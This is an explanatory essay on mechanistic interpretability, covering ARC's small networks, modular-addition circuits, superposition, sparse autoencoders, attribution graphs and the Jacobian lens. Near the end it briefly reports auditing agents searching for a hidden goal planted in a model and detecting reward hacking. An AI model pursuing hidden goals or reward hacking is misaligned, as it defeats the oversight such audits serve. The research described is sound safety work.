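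This objection is convincing against surprise accounting, which is much stricter than anything people ask of aerodynamics. It is less convincing against the comparison with sampling, because accuracy is a fair counterpart of lift, and circulation theory does let people deduce the lift of a thin wing. ARC also has a practical reason for excluding samples, since a few million tests will probably miss a dangerous behavior that occurs once in a billion runs, whereas a deduction from the weights might catch it.

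The 432-parameter network is also poorly understood by looser standards, such as whether people can predict the effect of a change. Researchers found by experiment that removing almost any unit damages the network, but they could not have predicted how much damage each removal would do. By contrast, an engineer can predict how halving the speed will change a wing's lift.

ARC's director, Paul Christiano, expects explanations of networks to meet the standards of physics eventually. In *Returning to ARC*, he argues that networks are "just quantitatively more complex" than systems that mathematicians and physicists have explained. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist. He also hopes that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network, but thinks this is less likely than not. In his talk *Explaining computational phenomena* (2026), he drew on the history of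 mathematics to argue for both claims. That history is encouraging, but it contains mostly phenomena that people found interesting enough to study, and gradient descent, the usual training method, does not select networks for being interesting to people.

### A network that adds like a clock

One of the best explanations of a trained network is of a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. It had learned *modular addition*, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. The transformer worked with 113 numbers instead of 12 and had more than 200,000 weights, about 500 times as many as the network that ARC could not explain.

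The researchers noticed that some of its activations rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased, which suggested sines and cosines. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises the algorithm they found as turning the two inputs into rotations, adding the rotations, and then rotating back by each possible answer. In symbols, let a and b be the inputs, p the number of hours on the clock, and w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network first represents a and b by their sines and cosines, and then combines them:

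cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, it then calculates a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The inputs 8 and 6 become 240 and 180 degrees, which add up to 420 degrees, or 60 after subtracting a full turn. The answer 2 is also at 60 degrees, so it scores cos(0) = 1, but the answer 3 scores nearly as much, cos(30°) = 0.87. Adding the scores for a second frequency, k = 5, widens the gap. The answer 2 then scores 2, the answer 3 scores 0.87 − 0.87 = 0, and no wrong answer scores more than 1. On a clock with 113 hours, the correct answer outscores its neighbours by only 0.0015 at k = 1, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied used about five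 frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing the few frequencies it relied on ruined its answers, while removing all the others did no harm. The account also helped to explain how the network learned. It first memorised its examples and only much later, apparently suddenly, began to answer new sums. By measuring how much the network relied on the important frequencies, the researchers divided its training into three phases, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) lists as memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The trigonometric circuit had been growing long before the network's answers to new sums improved.

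This explanation is short, covers all 12,769 possible sums and correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Unlike ARC, the researchers could draw on trigonometry that mathematicians had worked out centuries earlier, and their task, modular addition, is highly symmetrical. Adding one to a and subtracting one from b leaves the answer unchanged, so the same few equations work for every pair. Finding the second-largest of ten numbers has some symmetry too, since reordering the numbers doesn't change the second-largest value, but a recurrent network reads the numbers in order and treats early and late ones differently.

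### The Clock and the Pizza

Other networks trained on the same task work differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the trigonometric method the Clock algorithm and describes an alternative, the Pizza algorithm. A network using the Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between two hours on the clock face instead of adding their angles.

Take the hours 8 and 6. The halfway point lies in the direction of 7. For 11 and 3, which also add up to 2 on a 12-hour clock, it lies in the direction of 1. Since 1 and 7 are opposite each other, both points are on the same line through the centre. So are the halfway points of all the other pairs that add up to 2, and each possible sum has its own line, like a cut across a pizza. The formula for the halfway point shows why:

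(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × sin(w(a + b)/2)

The sum a + b determines the line, and the difference a − b determines how far along it the point lies. The network only has to identify the line. This fails for 10 and 4 because they are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre, which lies on every line. More generally, a Pizza network is less confident when its two inputs are far apart at a given frequency, while a Clock network is equally confident for all pairs. Researchers can use this difference to tell the two types of network apart.

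As the researchers varied width and attention strength, networks switched sharply from one algorithm to the other. Attention carries information between tokens. If it can respond to its inputs, it can multiply values from a and b, as the Clock algorithm requires, but if it is fixed to mix the two equally, it can only average them. Many networks also ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once, and some used more complicated methods.

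Whether these networks have different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets people identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In one Pizza network working with 59 numbers, a group of units responded most strongly at about every fourth number. That narrows the answer to about 15 candidates, and groups with other spacings rule out the wrong ones. Units in a Clock network narrow the answer in much the same way.

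Both descriptions can be right. The distinction between Clock and Pizza is necessary to explain why the network is less confident about some pairs, but not why it needs several frequencies. But researchers have no agreed rule for deciding when two networks count as having the same explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) studies this problem and proposes a way to estimate whether two networks share an explanation without first explaining either one. Mathematicians have also proved that some common criteria don't single out one explanation.

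### A dispute over shuffled cards

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group. Researchers have trained networks to take two shuffles and name the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other.

In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda proposed that these networks use *representations*. A representation assigns a matrix, or table of numbers, to each shuffle, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Their proposal extends the Clock algorithm, in which rotations serve as the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined similar networks and argued instead that the units sort shuffles into *cosets*, such as the 24 shuffles that move the top card to third place. If the first shuffle moves the top card to third place and the second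 moves the third card to the bottom, the combination moves the top card to the bottom. That rules out 96 of the 120 possible answers, and other units can rule out more.

The two accounts are more similar than they sound, because one natural set of matrices records where each card goes. Both groups could read every weight, and the mathematics they used is more than a century old, but they still disagreed about which of two familiar ideas described the network.

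Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to reconcile the accounts. They found that the units use small sets of directions, and that the matrices of a representation only reorder the directions within each set. They used this description to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The proof ran about three times as fast as trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone.

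Wu and colleagues studied networks with a single layer of hidden units, trained on a task that mathematicians understand completely. They tested their account of how the networks work by using it to derive a guarantee. This is a stronger test than checking that an account sounds right or fits a few experiments, because any part of the network that the account gets wrong weakens the guarantee. More than half of the networks did not get a strong guarantee, which shows how much remained unexplained.

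### Ideas or labour

These networks are difficult partly because studying them takes a lot of work. ARC's researchers needed patience more than new ideas for the networks with 10 and 32 parameters, and Wu and colleagues made progress by examining the weights more carefully than others had. Several researchers and a few readers have worked on the 432-parameter network, but they have spent very little time on it compared with the decades physicists spent on the drag of a cylinder.

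However, more of the same work would probably not be enough. Checking cases stops being useful as an explanation long before a computer becomes unable to do it, and finding one unit's role at a time does not show how the errors combine. ARC's researchers expect they would need a largely automatic method that combines both approaches, and nobody has designed one yet. The limit is conceptual, because people have the numbers but lack a theory of how to combine them.

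Language models may soon make this easier to test by supplying the labour. Hilton says that many entries in the early round of a contest ARC held on networks with random weights appear to have come from people working with language models. If such models can explain the 432-parameter network by applying known ideas for a few weeks, the obstacle was mostly labour. If they fail, the right idea may still be missing, or the network may have no short explanation. People already understand how to find the second-largest of ten numbers, and ARC's hand-built network does it slightly more accurately than the trained one. They can't explain how the trained network's particular 432 parameters do it, and nothing in training favoured a tidy set of parameters.

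## Finding the units of computation in large language models

A large language model can have several hundred million times as many parameters as the network that ARC could not explain, so researchers look for better pieces to describe it with, called features, instead of trying to explain its units one by one. They often compare this search to looking through a microscope. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suggest that features are the basic units of computation in a model, as cells are the building blocks of living things. They warn against taking the analogy too literally, because cells are well defined, while their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

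Chris Olah, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, had already used the comparison in a 2020 essay with colleagues that treats interpretability as a natural science. The history of the microscope is more complicated than the comparison suggests. Robert Hooke saw and named cells in a slice of cork in 1665, but more than 170 years passed before anyone had a theory that made them the units of life. Theodor Schwann argued in 1839 that both animals and plants consist of cells. A good view of cells did not keep his theory free of error, since he also claimed that new cells form much as crystals do, which Olah and colleagues point out was badly wrong.

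The tools that find features could be measuring instruments or theories about what the units are. Strictly speaking, they are theories, because they supply new variables, but training a dictionary of 30 million features seems more like building a telescope than like having Prandtl's idea. The distinction matters because a larger dictionary might improve the resolution, but it won't help if the model doesn't compute with the kind of features the dictionary contains.

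### Three features in two dimensions

Early work on image networks often treated single neurons as the units of computation. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) follows what is now the usual practice and defines a feature as an interpretable property and, formally, as a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, such as the first being twice as active as the second. A direction need not be an interpretable property, since a model could use one that means nothing to people.

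The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

feature A: (1, 0)

feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)

feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

We can measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. If only A is present, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The wrong readings for B and C are called *interference*. A relu turns these negative readings into 0, so the network recovers the right answer. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present at strength 1, the activations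 cancel to (0, 0), and all three readings are 0.

This arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each is present in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about one input in 3,400, compared with half of all inputs if each is present half the time. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks to store features. They found that the networks used superposition when the features were rare, but kept only the most important features, at right angles to each other, when the features were common.

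Neither unit in the example stands for a feature. The first unit takes the value 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so it is hard to tell what it does by studying it alone. Features interfere with each other much less when there are more units. Two random directions among 10,000 units typically interfere by about 0.01, so even if a hundred other features are active at full strength, their combined interference is usually around 0.1. A model of that size can represent far more features than it has units.

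Single neurons can be a reasonable choice, though. Hu and colleagues point out that some units in image networks have a clear meaning and that altering them changes the output. They recommend testing the choice of unit as a hypothesis, instead of assuming that a model works at whatever level a method gave results.

### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to undo superposition. If x is the list of activations at one point in a model, then

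f = relu(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first line turns the activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, f. The second turns f back into an approximation of the activations, x̂. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss, which is the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty pushes most strengths to 0, and λ controls its size. In the example above, a good autoencoder would turn (1, 0) into the strengths 1, 0 and 0, with A as the only feature present.

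The penalty amounts to an assumption about what features are. Suppose a model records colour and shape separately, with "red" as (1, 0) and "round" as (0, 1). A red ball gives the activations (1, 1). Describing them with both features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for "red and round", pointing diagonally, describes them equally well at a strength of √2, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. If red balls are common and the dictionary has room, training will favour the combined feature, although the model never used one. More recordings of the same kind won't correct the mistake, because both descriptions fit them perfectly.

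In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested how much dictionaries depend on chance by training autoencoders on the same activations and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on part of a model with 8 billion parameters, shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses. TopK, the design that recovered the most features in Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, varied more between seeds than an older design.

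This instability could still come from limited measurement. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. By the same method, if each dictionary found 131,000 features at random and shared 30 per cent of them with the next dictionary, the model would have about 131,000/0.3, or 440,000, features. The true number would be higher if some features are easier to find than others. On this view, researchers need larger dictionaries. The red ball example suggests instead that each seed leads to a different way of dividing the same activations, and that the model has no fixed set of features.

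Hu and colleagues mention later research that suggests an intermediate view. Individual features varied between training runs, but the *subspaces* they occupied were reproducible. A subspace is a set of directions taken together, such as a plane, and many different pairs of directions can define the same plane.

Some models seem to compute with two-dimensional planes. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. Changing a model's position on the circle changed its answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A dictionary could list a separate feature for each day but leave out their order around the circle, and that order helps explain how the model adds days.

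In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionaries help people detect harmful requests, including requests worded quite differently from the training examples. They compared them with a *linear probe*, which learns a single direction from examples labelled as harmful or harmless. The probe was nearly perfect, while classifiers built from a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority. The model evidently had a usable direction for harmful intent, and the dictionary had no good match for it. But people had hoped that dictionaries would reveal things nobody had thought to look for, which a probe cannot do.

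### From features to a wiring diagram

Even a perfect list of features would leave out how a model gets from one feature to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces these steps with *transcoders*. A transformer has small networks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) between its attention layers, which process the information at each token. Unlike an autoencoder, which reproduces the activations it receives, a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features can therefore take the MLP's place.

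In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ)·x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ)·a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the list of activations at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the list of feature strengths at that layer, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of its MLP. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to 0. The loss again adds squared error to a penalty, but the penalty for each feature is now λ times tanh(c × length of its decoder weights × strength), where c is a constant and tanh is a function that levels off at 1. A very strong feature therefore adds hardly more to the penalty than a fairly strong one, so the penalty comes close to counting active features. This favors a combined "red and round" feature even more, because it adds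 about λ to the penalty, while separate "red" and "round" features would add about 2λ.

Ameisen and colleagues first replaced every MLP in a small 18-layer language model with the features. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test prompts excluded those that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 per cent confidence. Using more features improved the match, as one would expect of an instrument with improving resolution.

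To study one prompt, they make the substitute exact for that prompt. They add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the features get wrong, and they freeze the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and tokens, and a contribution from an earlier feature equals

strength of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

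Suppose a "Texas" feature with strength 4 has a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and a "say a capital" feature with strength 3 has a weight of 0.4 to the same feature. They contribute 2 and 1.2. If an error node contributes −0.2, the total is 3, and the "Texas" feature contributes two thirds of it.

An *attribution graph* shows features as points and their contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the points that least affect the output. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the points and explains about 80 per cent of the behaviour that the full graph explained. It often still has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers then label each feature by looking at text that activates it, group similar features by hand, and test the resulting explanation by altering the original model.

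### Dallas and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. When they asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered Austin. The graph contained both a path from Dallas to Austin through Texas features and a direct path. They then tested the Texas path in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

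They also studied a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second line, written by the model, ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break before the second line, and altering them there changed how the line ended. They found planned words like this in about half the poems they examined. They had expected the model to find a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The result therefore favours the comparison with microscopes, since a tool that merely reflected its makers' expectations would not have produced it.

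Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their published examples are a biased sample and that even those capture a small fraction of what the model does. Some of their checks are weaker than they look. When they alter a feature, they hold the activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

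The original graphs did not explain attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues had their 18-layer model complete the abbreviation of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". The graph showed how the model got the letters DAG, but the word "National" had almost no role in it, probably because that word mattered by directing attention, which the researchers had frozen. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, researchers from Anthropic and four other organisations have worked together to reproduce and extend the method.

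### Networks with fewer connections

In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by training small transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so each unit could affect only a few others. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

In one task, Gao and colleagues traced from start to finish how a model closes quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the first layer, one unit detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

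This is good evidence that single units can be meaningful when a network has few connections. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary models, whose weights are mostly not zero. Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Aircraft designers also make their work easier through the shapes they choose. Air flows smoothly around a streamlined wing, and engineers can calculate that flow far more easily than the wake behind a brick.

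### Reading activations as words

Other tools translate activations into language. Researchers can train one model to answer questions about another's activations, or train a *natural-language autoencoder*, in which one network describes activations in text and another tries to reconstruct them from the text alone. The text can express ideas that no single feature captures. But Gurnee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that such methods are expensive and may produce plausible descriptions of things that are not in the activations.

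Gurnee and colleagues propose a cheaper tool, the *Jacobian lens*. They make a tiny change to the activations h at some layer and calculate how this changes the activations at the last layer, for the current token and all later ones. Averaging the result over 1,000 prompts gives a table of slopes, J. The lens then gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score:

scores = W_U·norm(J·h)

where norm rescales the activations and W_U is the table with which the model normally turns its last activations into words. High scores go to words that such activations make the model more likely to produce at some point, on average over many contexts.

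For example, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 without writing it out while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence, and partway through, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

They also tested whether these directions matter more than others. They asked the model to think of an item from a given category, such as a sport, and name it. They then swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item. The lens directions accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in a typical concept's representation. Swapping only the part along those directions put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped everything else at the same magnitude.

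The remainder still does a lot of processing. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues highlight an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens directions while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, but it continued writing in Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such processing to the brain circuits that adjust people's posture without their noticing.

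The lens makes a strong assumption of its own, since it has exactly one direction for each token. So a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document, shows up as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". Gurnee and colleagues also say that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates those words, and that they can't interpret some lists at all.

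Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main results with colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model with public weights. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes or the model's weaker abilities. The model's vocabulary also affects what the lens shows. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean", and these appeared in the lens at puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text. When the researchers pushed the activations away from these tokens, the model missed the point more often. For example, given the pun that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Nanda calls these results preliminary and can't rule out that the push simply damaged the model. He suspects that models with English vocabularies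 have the same feature, but that a lens with one direction per token can't show it.

Language models can also investigate other models. In 2025 Anthropic gave an AI agent several tools, including autoencoder features, to examine a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The agent found the goal in 13 per cent of single investigations, and a system that pooled many investigations found it 42 per cent of the time. Gurnee and colleagues later gave the Jacobian lens to an auditing agent. In Nanda's summary, the lens did moderately better than autoencoders and about as well as natural-language autoencoders in some settings. It did much worse at detecting unexpected switches of language and *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by unintended means. Nanda is also unsure that the answers used to mark these tests were right, because he doesn't fully trust the natural-language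 autoencoders that helped produce them. Agents can do much of the searching through features, but they still depend on the features or words their tools provide.

### What people want from the tools

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that he hoped something like a brain scan for AI could reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He said researchers had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If that is right, researchers have broadly the right idea of what to look for, and most of the remaining work is finding it.

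Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied a few weeks later that the quest for mechanisms is misguided. They listed a decade of methods that had delivered less than they promised, and argued that it may be impossible to compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation a person could grasp. They preferred to study and control large-scale patterns of activations, much as meteorologists predict weather without following molecules. Their argument is strong against a short and complete account of a model but weaker against partial accounts, since Lindsey and colleagues needed only a few steps to explain the Dallas answer and then predict the effect of swapping states. Hendrycks and Hiscott's approach also relies on directions in activation space, so it shares one of the main assumptions behind dictionaries.

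In December 2025 Nanda and his team proposed a pragmatic programme in which researchers pick a problem that matters for safety, measure progress on a task whose answers they can check, and try the simplest method first, even if that means just reading what a model writes as it reasons. The same month, Gao defended the ambitious goal of full understanding. He argued that several explanations, including worrying ones, often fit a model's behaviour, and that knowing the mechanism makes it easier to choose between them. He compared this to using a debugger instead of printing a program's intermediate results. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count both programmes among six orientations in the field and ask, for all six, whether understanding models makes them safer.

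A pragmatic researcher doesn't have to decide whether features are real, just as the Wright brothers didn't need a theory of lift to fly. But we would not learn much from pragmatic success about why networks are harder to explain than wings. Gao's programme bears on that question more directly, because we could learn from its failure.

### Telling an instrument from an idea

The case for calling these tools instruments is that researchers keep seeing more with them. Researchers who could examine only neurons could not have seen a model plan a rhyme a line ahead or represent "seven" without writing it. Larger versions of the tools also work better, and one tool has revealed things its makers did not expect.

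The argument for calling these tools theories is that their makers had to decide in advance what a feature is. In an autoencoder, a feature is a direction that is seldom active, and in the Jacobian lens it is a token. Enlarging a tool without changing its form does not help where its assumption fails, as with the circle that represents the days of the week or an idea that takes a whole phrase to express. Engels and colleagues needed the idea of looking for circles, not new data. Heap and colleagues' work on random networks also showed that a feature people can name may not be something the model learned.

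One way to decide is to check whether methods with different assumptions pick out the same units in the same model. The philosopher Ian Hacking made a similar argument about microscopes in 1981, saying that people are right to believe in a structure when instruments based on unrelated physical processes all show it. There is already a little evidence of such agreement in language models. Gurnee and colleagues found that the intermediate results of a sum matter in particular bands of layers, one after another. As Nanda notes, they got the same bands when they replaced the lens directions with ones calculated from average differences in activations. This is better evidence for the order of the steps than for any particular list of units. Dictionaries trained with different seeds agree less, although they share all their assumptions.

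Another test is to vary a tool's size and its definition of a feature separately. The obstacle would mostly be resolution if larger dictionaries agreed more with one another and attribution graphs went from explaining half of all prompts to nearly all of them without a new definition. It would be conceptual if both measures stopped improving and researchers then did better on the same activations by looking for curves or subspaces. So far, the failures studied most closely look more like the second case, because researchers had complete access to the activations and the mismatch lay in how the tools divided them. But few of these studies varied size and definition separately, so the evidence is not strong.

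It also matters whether the units carry over from one model to another. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that attempts to understand networks would be practically doomed if similar networks did not form similar circuits, because each network could have its own procedure for the same task. This seems too pessimistic about understanding a single model, but it is right about a general theory. The partial replication on Qwen is mildly encouraging, though Qwen is also a transformer trained on a lot of human text.

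Finally, the units might pass all these tests and still be too numerous to help much on their own. If a model has a billion features, a correct list of them would be no easier to understand than its weights. Biologists faced the same difficulty with the human body, which has roughly 30 trillion cells. They explain it through cell types, tissues and organs, which they had to work out separately.

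## Mathematical results on what complete data can determine

After finding the right units in a language model, researchers would still have to work out what computation those units carry out. Mathematicians and computer scientists have examined whether a network has only one correct explanation and whether a thorough search will find it. They know every weight and activation in the networks they study, so poor measurement can't account for their results.

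### Two explanations of four units

The logical function XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. This network computes it with four units, where x and y are each 0 or 1:

h1 = relu(x − y)

h2 = relu(y − x)

h3 = relu(x + y)

h4 = relu(x + y − 1)

output = h1 + h2 + h3 − 2·h4

An output above 0.5 counts as true. If x is 1 and y is 0, the units take the values 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the output is 2. If both inputs are 1, the units take the values 0, 0, 2 and 1, and the output is 0.

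The *circuit error* is the share of inputs on which a circuit disagrees with the whole network when all the other units are set to 0. Four units make 16 possible circuits, and six have zero error. The two smallest of these contain two units each. The circuit with h1 and h2 computes "x without y, or y without x", and the one with h3 and h4 computes "at least one, but not both". Both are ordinary definitions of XOR, and circuit error gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

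Even a single circuit can have several interpretations, just as one electronic gate can compute "and" or "or". The unit h1 computes "x but not y" if its value of 1 stands for "true", and "if x, then y" if 0 does. The same choice exists for h2, so there are four ways to read the pair.

In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. For one XOR network they found dozens of circuits with no error and, on average, hundreds of consistent interpretations of each. They also started from an algorithm and searched the network for activations that behave like its variables. Several algorithms fitted perfectly, and a single algorithm could fit several parts of the network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the same problem with circuits in language models.

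The four readings of h1 and h2 translate exactly into each other, so the choice between them is harmless, like choosing whether to measure a shelf's height from the floor or the ceiling. The two circuits, however, are not equivalent. If x and y are both 0.5, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Each also leads to wrong predictions about damage. If the network relied on h1 and h2, it would fail without h1 and keep working without h4, but it keeps working without h1 and fails without h4. If it relied on h3 and h4, it would fail without h3, but it keeps working. A circuit error of zero shows that part of a network could do the task alone, but not how the whole network does it.

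Deleting units in combination gives a better explanation. The network still works without h1 and h2, or without h3 and h4, but fails without h1 and h3. It contains two methods, either of which is enough. Hu and colleagues describe a similar experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. When experimenters briefly silenced one side of a region involved in planning, activity there recovered quickly. When they silenced both sides, it had not recovered by the end of the delay. Either side could apparently hold the plan and restore it to the other, which silencing one side alone would not have shown.

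### When an algorithm describes a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a more demanding test of an explanation. Researchers already know the low-level causes in a network, so the difficulty is deciding when a simpler algorithm summarizes them faithfully. The method replaces many variables with a few, like the coarse-graining of a fluid, but the algorithm must also give the right result when someone intervenes on the network.

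A simplified version of an example from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, shows how this works. A network receives four inputs, each 0 or 1. The proposed algorithm has three variables besides the inputs:

B1: are the first two inputs the same?

B2: are the last two inputs the same?

C: do B1 and B2 have the same answer?

The network itself contains no yes or no, only these calculations:

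h1 = relu(x1 − x2), h2 = relu(x2 − x1)

h3 = relu(x3 − x4), h4 = relu(x4 − x3)

y = relu(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) + relu(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)

To compare them, we need a translation in which B1 is "yes" if h1 equals h2, B2 is "yes" if h3 equals h4, and C is "yes" if y is 0.

Suppose we run the network on 1, 1, 0, 0. All four units are 0, so y is 0 and the answer is "yes". We then replace h1 and h2 with the values they take on a different input, 1, 0, 0, 0, which are 1 and 0. This makes y equal to 1, which translates as "no". We can also translate the change first. On the second input B1 is "no", so we set B1 to "no" in the algorithm and leave B2 at "yes". They differ, so C is "no", as before.

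The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two routes always end in the same place:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network, τ translates states and ω translates changes. Mathematicians say that the two routes *commute*. In practice researchers try many swaps like this one and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the percentage of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. In this example the accuracy is 100 per cent.

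A wrong translation can fail this test. Suppose someone claims that h1 alone represents B1. B1 is "no" for both 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0, because the first two values differ in each, but h1 is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. Copying h1 from the second run into the first makes every unit 0, so the network answers yes. Copying B1 in the same way changes nothing, so the algorithm still answers no.

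*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement about interventions is not enough to locate each variable. Researchers therefore often also require each variable of the algorithm to correspond to a separate group of units, as B1 does to h1 and h2.

### A translation that fits anything

In most trained networks, a variable is spread over many overlapping units. Researchers therefore transform the activations, for example by rotating them, and look for separate variables in the result. They have to decide how complicated a transformation to allow.

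Philosophers faced a similar question about physical objects. In 1990 John Searle argued that if computation is only a pattern someone can map onto physical states, then the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since the wall's molecules go through enough states to match. David Chalmers replied that a genuine computer must have separate parts that affect each other as the program requires, even in situations that never arise. Causal abstraction makes this reply precise, but the reply is much weaker if people can redefine the parts however they like.

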